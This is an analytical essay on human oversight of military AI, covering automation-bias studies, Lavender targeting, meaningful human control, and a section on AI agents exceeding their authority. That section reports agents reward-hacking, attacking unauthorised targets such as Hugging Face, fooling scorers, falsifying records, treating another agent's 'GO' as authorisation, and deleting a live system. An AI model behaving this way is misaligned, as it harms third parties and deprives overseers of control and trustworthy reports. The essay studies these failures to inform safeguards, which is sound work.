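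How much attention each target gets also depends on the number of targets. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the targets US forces could strike in a day. With 17 times the analysis and ten times the targets, each target would get 1.7 times as much attention as before. But if collecting still took 80% of the shift, the analyst would have two hours for analysis, and each target would get a third less attention than before. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection by someone with an interest in the programme's reputation, so the calculation can't show which of these happened. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but its productivity figures measure speed and staffing, not mistakes.

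### Do people notice bad advice?

People who have enough time to check a machine's output may still judge it badly. They may tend to accept it without enough checking (automation bias) or reject good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion).

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the main experiment on aversion to AI and over-reliance on it in a military setting. In 2022 they tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and published the results in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. However, only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

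In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with ten or seven seconds for each, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wingtips and the tail. In most rounds, a teammate then offered an opinion, which was wrong half the time. The researchers described this teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

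The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at trials with wrong AI advice and, after adjusting for differences between the groups, estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often a person will accept the software's errors.

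The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they were told that the teammate had been extensively tested, but this description made almost no difference to the comparison group. The teammate described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one in this experiment, though relying on such a description is sensible when it is accurate.

Kahn and colleagues also report that participants rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, with almost no difference between the groups. This figure probably overstates how much people distrusted the software. The calculation uses 516 trials for the cadets, about as many as one would expect if it included every easy trial with AI advice. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching AI advice and kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure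 can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

The gap in automation bias between cadets and the public is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but it also selects them, and they were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they don't claim to have shown that training caused it.

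A headquarters at war would differ from this experiment in ways that probably make bad advice harder to notice. Participants gave their own answer before they heard the AI's, whereas an officer using Maven sees a yellow box already drawn around the suspected target. The survey took about 12 minutes, while an officer may work a 12-hour shift. Half of the advice was wrong, which gave participants plenty of chances to become suspicious.

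Good software makes far fewer mistakes, which makes them harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose 20 reviewers share 1,000 recommendations an hour, 10 of which are wrong. Each reviewer would see 50 recommendations an hour and, on average, one error every two hours. After a week in which pressing "approve" has caused no harm, an officer will find it hard to check the next recommendation as if it might be wrong.

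Distrusting software can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but crew members under great stress reported that it was descending towards them. Telling officers to be more sceptical of their software would have made that mistake more likely, so they need to know when it tends to be wrong.

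### The twenty-second checks

The best-known claim about cursory approval concerns Israel's Lavender software. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, reported in the Israeli magazine *+972* that the software had at one point early in the Gaza war marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources said officers typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

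The Israeli military denied this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the legal definition.

In a footnote that cites a *Washington Post* article of December 2024, Kahn and colleagues also call the claim about seconds likely incorrect and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. But a footnote that relies on one newspaper article can't settle the dispute. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* treats rubber-stamping in Gaza as already observed but adds no evidence. Outsiders can't decide between the accounts unless Israel releases records of how long its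 officers took and how many targets they rejected.

Both explanations could be partly true. One of Abraham's sources said he handled dozens of targets a day. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes, so if his account is accurate, the number of targets alone didn't force him to check them so quickly. His superiors may have decided that a longer check wasn't worth the trouble.

Abraham's article suggests why they might have thought so. His sources said that the army approved Lavender for wide use after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found it right about 90% of the time. A commander who accepts this figure is making an informed decision, in a sense, to tolerate errors in about one case in ten. If the rate held for 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. Confirming that the target is a man would catch very few of those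 errors, because a male teacher mistaken for a militant would pass the check.

### Better uses of the same hour

The 20 people in the earlier calculation have a combined 1,200 minutes of attention per hour. They can spend 72 seconds on each of 1,000 recommendations, or 20 minutes on each of 60. Most practical replies to the critics' argument are ways of choosing which recommendations should get more time.

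The simplest method is to check recommendations at random. Suppose again that 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a reviewer who studies a wrong one always notices the error.

| Recommendations checked at random | Chance of finding at least one error | Average share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 5% |
| 200 | 89% | 20% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 50% |

A staff that checks 50 targets will usually find no errors and will catch only 0.5 on average. Checking so few does almost nothing to protect the people near the other nine or ten wrong targets.

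Random checks are much better at detecting a rise in the software's overall error rate than at catching individual errors. Suppose the staff checks a random 50 of 1,000 planned strikes and halts them all if it finds three or more errors. If 10 of the 1,000 were errors, it would halt only about 1% of the time. If the error rate had risen tenfold, to 100 in the 1,000, it would halt about 89% of the time. But unless the staff holds the other 950 strikes until it finishes checking the sample, the check will protect only people near later targets.

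Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors the system's performance over time and fixes or retrains it. The XVIII Airborne Corps did some systemic oversight. Probasco reports that its soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. This gave them more control over the software than looking at each image a little longer would have.

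A second program can choose which recommendations the staff examines. Suppose it uses different evidence from the first and flags eight of the 10 errors, along with 5% of the sound recommendations. The staff would have about 58 recommendations to examine, with nearly 21 minutes for each, and could catch eight errors instead of an average of half an error.

Some recommendations are also much easier to check than to produce. A staff may take all day to work out a plan that matches 40 aircraft to 60 targets, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that each aircraft has enough fuel to get home. Confirming that the plan is the best available is much harder. Checking whether a blurred shape is a launcher takes about as much work as identifying it in the first place. An officer judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive can check the software's estimate of who lives nearby, but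 cannot calculate whether the harm is excessive.

How the software presents a recommendation also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best designs make people verify the output themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A display could require an officer to classify the vehicle before it shows the program's answer, much as in the aircraft experiment. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for the most important decisions.

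A headquarters could also reserve its slowest approval process for actions that nobody can undo. If 950 of the 1,000 recommendations only send a drone for another look and 50 are strikes, the 20 reviewers would have 24 minutes for each strike. But an action that looks easy to undo can lead to one that isn't. For example, nobody corrected the database entry behind the Minab strike for about seven years, although it would have been easy to do so.

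When a decision cannot wait even a minute, people can only set limits in advance. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. During a mass attack, waiting for approval could let more drones through, and more people could die. A commander can spend an afternoon beforehand studying the area, hours and kinds of target that the interceptor may attack, far longer than anyone could spend on a single interception.

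Limits on a system work only if they cover whatever might go wrong. An order to attack drones over a particular river tonight probably comes close, as long as no friendly aircraft are there, but an order to attack fighters in a particular district doesn't, because so much depends on what the people there are doing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy but objects to extending it from air defence to ground combat and cities. Developers train modern AI systems instead of programming them rule by rule, so it's hard to predict how they will behave in conditions unlike their training. A commander who approves limits for such a system may therefore know exactly where it is allowed to act without knowing what it will do there.

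A headquarters could test whether its approvals amount to control by inserting false recommendations into the queue during exercises, much as airport security services project images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. If reviewers with 72 seconds caught 18 of 20 planted errors, the critics would be wrong about that headquarters. If they caught only two, the commander would have to slow the process down or stop counting the approval as a safeguard.

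### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

The critics usually want a legal standard called "meaningful human control", a term the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. It requires people to understand and be able to direct a use of force, not merely approve it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, extends the concern from weapons to the software behind decisions about whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. Requiring a person to fire the weapon isn't enough to ensure human control of these decisions, because that person can still be following the software's judgement.

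The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify how much control is meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The first, which they call "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the commander wants launchers destroyed but villagers spared, the system should hold its fire when a launcher drives into a village, and it should do so because of the villagers.

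The second condition, "tracing", requires that for anything the system does, at least one person involved at some stage from design to use understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for the result. That person doesn't have to be the operator. A lieutenant who approves a strike with no idea how the software fails doesn't meet the condition, nor does an engineer who knows how it fails but never expected it to be used for strikes.

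Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An interceptor drone acting on its own over a river could meet both if it reliably doesn't attack friendly aircraft and its commander understands it well. A targeting system could fail both even with an officer approving every strike, if the software doesn't account for a school and the officer has 72 seconds to decide and little training. The conditions therefore support both the critics' view that approval isn't sufficient for control and the military's view that it isn't always necessary.

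Tracking and tracing are hard to apply. Tracking requires the system to respond to reasons that its designers may not have listed, and a test can cover only some of those reasons. A dishonest government could also satisfy tracing on paper by naming a responsible officer for each system.

Meaningful human control sets a minimum for every case, even if that minimum is vague, whereas the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" varies from case to case. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the US government argued that the key issue was ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This is close to tracking, but it refers to commanders' intentions rather than moral reasons, so a system that faithfully carried out a reckless order would meet the American test.

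The flexibility is useful because a strict rule that someone must approve each shot would forbid Aegis's automatic mode, which few people want to ban. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the Senate the similar example of a planned space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch. He said the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating" and should allow for different levels of risk, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

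Outsiders can hardly ever show that a level of human judgement was inappropriate. ARI (2026) complained in a letter to the House and Senate armed services committees that federal law doesn't clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. Supporters of meaningful human control face the same problem. They would have to say whether 72 seconds is enough for meaningful control, which depends on what the officer can see and do in that time.

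The two competing standards are now being debated in different places. At the UN weapons talks on 1 September 2026, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch welcomed a draft text that combines prohibitions with regulations and emphasises the role of humans in the use of force (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). In Washington, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill in June that would write the Pentagon's phrase into law. The draft would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). An officer can be responsible for a strike without having had a realistic chance to notice that the target was wrong, so the bill would strengthen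 human control more if it also required the Pentagon to record how long officers spend on each recommendation and how many they reject.

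## When an AI agent exceeds its instructions

Even an officer who reviews every strike sees only what the software submits for approval, and an AI agent takes most of its steps without human approval. During tests in 2026, agents built on leading American models took steps their operators had not authorised, including some agents that broke into the computers of organisations nobody had told them to attack.

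### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a commander orders an agent to find a missile launcher and nominate it as a target. The agent has permission to redirect two drones and nothing else.

The simplest failure is a factual mistake. For example, an agent nominates a fuel truck as a target because it looks like a launcher. The agent has followed its instructions and stayed within its limits, and a better image would have prevented the mistake.

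An agent can also score well on the stated measure without achieving its purpose. For example, an agent that nominates launchers as targets might be scored on how many of them appear destroyed in later images. It can then raise its score by nominating launchers that other units have already destroyed, which does nothing to reduce enemy fire.

An agent may also act outside the authority it was given. Suppose neither of its two drones gets a clear view, so the agent uses another unit's login to take a third drone, which was escorting a convoy. It may then find the real launcher, and the strike may succeed. But somebody had decided that the convoy needed that drone, and the agent has overruled them without telling them.

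Better data would prevent the fuel truck mistake but might not prevent the other two failures, because an agent with accurate information can still inflate its score or take the drone. So one way to diagnose a failure is to correct the agent's information and see whether its behavior changes.

### How training can reward the wrong behaviour

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. They give a model many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring program usually checks the result and may not check how the model got it. If an attempt that broke a rule scores well, training makes rule-breaking more likely. This can happen without the model having a hostile aim or the developer intending it.

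OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a well-known early case in which a game-playing program circled to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race. It also describes a recent agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. In its written reasoning, it questioned whether this was allowed, then continued.

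An invented example shows how strongly training can reward unauthorised shortcuts. Suppose honest work succeeds on 20% of hard tasks and a shortcut succeeds on 60%, but a checker catches one shortcut in ten and gives it zero. With one point per success, the shortcut earns 0.54 points on average and honest work earns 0.20. To make the shortcut score lower on average than honest work, the developer would have to deduct more than 3.4 points each time the checker caught one. Even then, the model might learn to hide the shortcut, or to avoid it only when it recognises a test.

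If a task is impossible, an agent scores nothing for honest work, so any shortcut that even occasionally works scores better than giving up. Developers can change this by giving points for stopping and reporting the problem, which OpenAI says it now does.

OpenAI found that during one training run, a model increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the behaviour of the model behind its worst incident. Other companies' models have similar tendencies. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, reported that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

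### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's worst incident began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran the test in July 2026 with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to contact each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of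 a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and other activity in the same period gave agents administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Impossible tasks were a major reason this behavior began. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without using the specified flaws. In their messages, they assumed that a scorer would check how they had got the codes, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

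OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents were wrong about a fact and gained no points from what they did. They were trying to score points instead of doing the task, and they did so on computers they had no authority to enter.

In late July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as just completing a task and suggested that they may not have considered this cheating. Wijk and colleagues' account is better supported, because it draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' work and reasoning. They found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. Both accounts agree that the agents weren't trying to do damage, though this would matter little to the owner of a system they broke into.

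For a military reader, the most worrying detail is that one agent treated another's message as authorisation, although neither had any authority to give. The first agent had paused, reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. The other then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in.

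The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records because there were far too many for three people. The model made mistakes that they caught only later, and it was one of the two models involved in the attack. The counts are probably about right, but the investigators' account of the agents' reasons is less certain.

### Breaches at Anthropic and in British tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during its own security tests. Anthropic later reviewed four such incidents. In each, it had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected the model to the real internet. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that come with its released models. These incidents look most like factual mistakes, since the model's orders would have allowed it to attack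 a simulated company.

UK AISI also had an incident that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models did not. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

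The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Some of its prompts also misled the agent into thinking it could not solve the task within the rules. The instructions listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several that they were not, but OpenAI points out that the instructions didn't specify what agents were allowed to do on the open internet. The programmer Simon Willison found the result entirely unsurprising given the internet access and the missing filters. His criticism of the test is fair, but it doesn't explain why five of the seven models did not behave this way.

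Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If that was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attacks. To check this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that they repeatedly edited the model's summary of its earlier work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked, it said that attacking would harm real people.

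So a lack of information probably doesn't explain the behaviour. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rebuilt test was a simulation and the model may have detected signs of that. But its wrong conclusions all favoured the view that the situation wasn't real.

Anthropic replayed the original incident from a point after the agent's first attempts at the task had failed. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0–13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Because the replays started after those failures, 83% isn't the rate for a fresh task.

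### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September the institute published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, which it had tested before release in a simulation that touched no live systems. It had again switched off the filters against hacking. Astra completed supply-chain attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, planting malicious code in software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The first two percentages would fit 14 and 3 out of 48 runs. If each model had 48 runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

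The institute then tightened its instructions, listing the local systems that Astra was allowed to attack and ruling out everything else. Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside that list. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

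OpenAI reports the opposite trend in its own evaluations, where Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be right, because a newer model might stay within its limits more often than an older one in everyday programming but less often in a hard hacking task with its filters off. Astra is also more capable, so it may finish attacks that an older model would have started and abandoned. The institute's main caveat is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

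In late September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. By late October Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents, according to The Indian Express. None of the incidents described here involved a military system.

### Would military agents do the same?

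Armed forces mostly adapt general-purpose models from the same few companies instead of training their own. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop agents for military work. It has since fallen out with Anthropic, which refused to let its models run autonomous weapons, but the planned Agent Network shows that it still wants agents. A model adapted for military use will keep the tendencies it acquired in training unless later training removes them.

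War also creates the conditions that seem to bring out this behaviour. An agent ordered to find a launcher in a valley by dawn has an impossible task if the launcher left at midnight. A headquarters may run hundreds of agents that pass work to each other, and an agent that accepts another's "GO" is more dangerous when it can send fire orders. A military hacking unit would probably also want the developer's filters turned off, because they would block the work it bought the model for.

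The strongest reason for doubt is that nearly all the evidence comes from hacking tests. Operators had told these agents to break into something, and the agents broke into the wrong target. An agent that matches trucks to ammunition would not have been told to break into anything. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product.

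AI agents have caused trouble in ordinary work. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage.

A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough for a large force. If it applied to Astra's 29.2%, the rate would fall to about 0.3%, and an army that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would still have about 29 unauthorised attacks daily. This only illustrates scale, because the hundredfold reduction and the 29.2% come from different tests, and the army's tasks would be different.

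Secret military networks have no connection to the internet, so an agent there couldn't have reached Hugging Face. OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents offline, but it relied on software, and physical separation is much harder to get around. However, separation doesn't protect the other systems inside a military network, which may include the ones that carry fire orders.

A December test suggests how much an agent could do inside a computer network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the British institute told models to take over a simulated company network with strong defences and no internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A set-up error gave the newer models more access at the start than the researchers intended. The models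 were following orders, so the test measured their ability, not whether they would disobey. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

The incidents give a commander good reason to think an agent under pressure may exceed its authority, but almost no idea how often this would happen in a real headquarters. Until someone measures that, the sensible course is to set limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

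### Permissions and reversible actions

Having the drone system reject an agent's login is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to touch the third drone. Astra, for example, still attacked occasionally after the institute had tightened its instructions. Each agent can have its own login that works only for the two drones and expires at dawn. Other agents shouldn't be able to expand that login's access, and the system should treat any request for more authority as refused until a named person approves it.

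Permissions don't stop an agent from using an allowed action badly. An agent allowed to redirect two drones can still send them to the wrong valley. One allowed to write messages can mislead someone with wider authority into acting for it, as Mythos 5 tried to do with the software maintainer. Permissions also tend to grow. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, operators check their work less critically and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. If permissions expire, someone at least has to decide whether to renew them.

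Making actions reversible limits the damage when permissions fail. If the Amazon agent could only have prepared the deletion for a person to confirm, that person might have stopped it. A military agent can draft an order without sending it, or work on a copy of the target list while the original stays in use. But returning a drone to the convoy doesn't undo an ambush that happened while it was away, and a rocket strike on a house can't be reversed.

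Delays can be harmful in war too. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The launcher in the example is in the open for only 20 minutes, so a check that took the full 30 minutes would finish too late.

### Records that somebody reads

A record of everything an agent does helps investigators afterwards, and can help stop the agent in time if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. In late May, about seven weeks before the security alert that exposed the incident, one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI says its automated monitoring, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted its security team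 more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The agent must also not be able to change the record. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to fool the scorer. The ones they noticed were all small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A headquarters should therefore keep its records on a separate system that agents can't write to, and compare them with the data that the drones and radios send about themselves.

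### Stopping a system that people depend on

Cutting off agents can stop an attack. The attack on Hugging Face faded after many of the agents stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. But agents inside OpenAI continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. Whoever stops a system has to reach every copy of it in time. Chin and colleagues count insufficient reach and slow reactions among the ways people lose control, and neither requires an especially intelligent machine.

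If an office program misbehaves, its users can turn it off for an afternoon. Stopping an air defence system during an attack may kill the people it was protecting, so its commander has to weigh that danger against the danger of leaving it running.

Suppose eight missiles are approaching a city, and each one that gets through will kill ten people. An AI system will stop seven of them, but it has started to behave oddly and may shoot down an airliner with 200 people on board. If the system is left on, the expected number of deaths is ten plus 200 times the chance that it hits the airliner.

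| If the commander switches the AI system off | Missiles that get through | Expected deaths | Switching off saves lives if the chance of hitting the airliner is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces it | 8 | 80 | 35% |
| An older automatic system takes over and stops five | 3 | 30 | 10% |

A commander might reasonably stop sooner than this, because shooting down an airliner is a different kind of wrong from failing to stop a missile. Either way, the older system makes acting on a suspicion much less risky. The commander may also be able to stop only part of the AI system, for example by blocking new targets while it finishes intercepting missiles it has already identified, or by limiting it to one direction of fire.

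These options exist only if someone built them before the attack and the crew has practised using them. A force that retires its older system to save money, or lets its crews forget how to run it, raises the threshold from 10% to 35%, and its commanders may not find this out until the missiles are on their way.

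## Speed, rivalry between states and escalation

Having a person check a military decision takes time, and some officials and companies argue that a country with serious rivals can't spare it. They say that the side that decides faster wins, that people are the slowest part of a decision, and that rivals will soon take people out of their decisions. They conclude that a state that keeps its officers involved will lose.

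### Who makes the argument from speed

The Department of War (2026) wrote that "speed wins" in the AI strategy that Hegseth signed in January. He also told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its users want.

Most of Hegseth's memo is about how fast the military adopts AI. He wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also wants officials to measure how long operations take from start to finish, but he doesn't order the military to end human approval of strikes. A force could update its software every month and still have an officer review each target, so the case for adopting AI quickly doesn't by itself support removing people from these decisions.

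The Navy's 2026 AI strategy repeats the trade-off between slowness and imperfect alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy's main measure of success is "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to a military response. If the Navy judges a headquarters by this measure without also counting mistakes, the headquarters can improve its score by reviewing less. In its April targeting doctrine, the Pentagon goes further and foresees AI that initiates actions.

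Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) contains one of the fullest versions of the argument. The company says that keeping people in the loop stalls action, and it wants commanders "on the loop" instead. It would profit if officials agreed, because it builds planning and alerting agents for the Pentagon and recommends turning such prototypes into fully funded programmes. Its position is milder than its slogans suggest, since it expects attacks on individuals, fighting in cities and actions that could widen a war to need a direct human decision, even if that slows action. In one passage it describes being "on the loop" as choosing among courses of action, which most people would call approving a plan.

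Researchers at the Pentagon's National Defense University have made related arguments. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, expects differences in decision-making ability and speed to be decisive, and wants people to exercise authority "at machine speed". But she also thinks human approval helps control escalation. A month earlier, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, wrote that rivals' plans put pressure on American forces to adopt AI faster, which can leave less room for evaluation and debate. Both are short essays without data, so they are better evidence of what people at the university believe than of whether those beliefs are true.

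### When a faster decision helps

Scale AI compares a faster military to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. That player would almost certainly win, but a chess player can see the whole board, and a chess move takes effect at once and uses no fuel or ammunition.

The value of speed depends on how long the opportunity lasts. If a staff cuts the time it needs to strike a target from 40 minutes to 15, it can hit a launcher that stays in the open for 20. A further cut to five minutes might let it strike before the launcher fires, which could save many lives. Neither cut matters much for a bridge that will still be there next week.

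Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that if software drafts an ammunition delivery plan in minutes, planners can either respond faster or use the time saved to review the plan for longer and explore alternatives. The premise that faster decisions win therefore holds for some targets, provided the decisions are also good.

### How much time approval takes

Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes from first sighting to explosion, and an officer's approval takes 10 of them. Removing the approval shortens the cycle to 50 minutes, making it only 1.2 times as fast. In general, removing a step that takes a share *p* of the cycle makes the cycle 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Apart from the 72-hour air tasking cycle, the figures in this table are invented.

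| Task | Whole cycle | Approval | Cycle without approval | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned air strike | 72 hours | 1 hour | 71 hours | 1.01 |
| Artillery strike | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.2 |
| The same strike after software speeds up the other steps | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 |
| Shooting down a missile | 40 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 4 |
| Cutting an infected computer off a network | 10 minutes 1 second | 10 minutes | 1 second | About 600 |

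The third row is the best counterargument to the 1.2 figure because approval takes up a larger share of the cycle once software shortens the other steps.

For aircraft, most of the possible gain comes from automating staff work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. Matching aircraft to missions now takes 12 to 18 hours. Software could do it in minutes, and the step would take a few hours with review. Writing the orders, which now takes six hours, would take only as long as people need to check them. They doubt that software can reliably choose weapons and plan each attack, which still takes experienced officers. Orders also go out 12 hours before the day's flying begins, and units need time to brief crews and load and fuel the aircraft.

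If software cut those 60 hours to 20, the whole cycle would take 32 hours, less than half as long as before. Removing an hour of approval would then shorten it by only about 3%.

Supplies also limit how fast a unit can fire. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster artillery targeting will make units run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too. A unit that receives 40 rockets a day can fire one every 36 minutes on average. An officer who takes 10 minutes over each strike delays every rocket, but the unit can still fire all 40.

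The Decoder relays a report that a Navy AI program cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to 10 minutes. If an officer then spent an hour checking the result, the task would still take less than a hundredth of the original time.

### Missile defence and cyber defence

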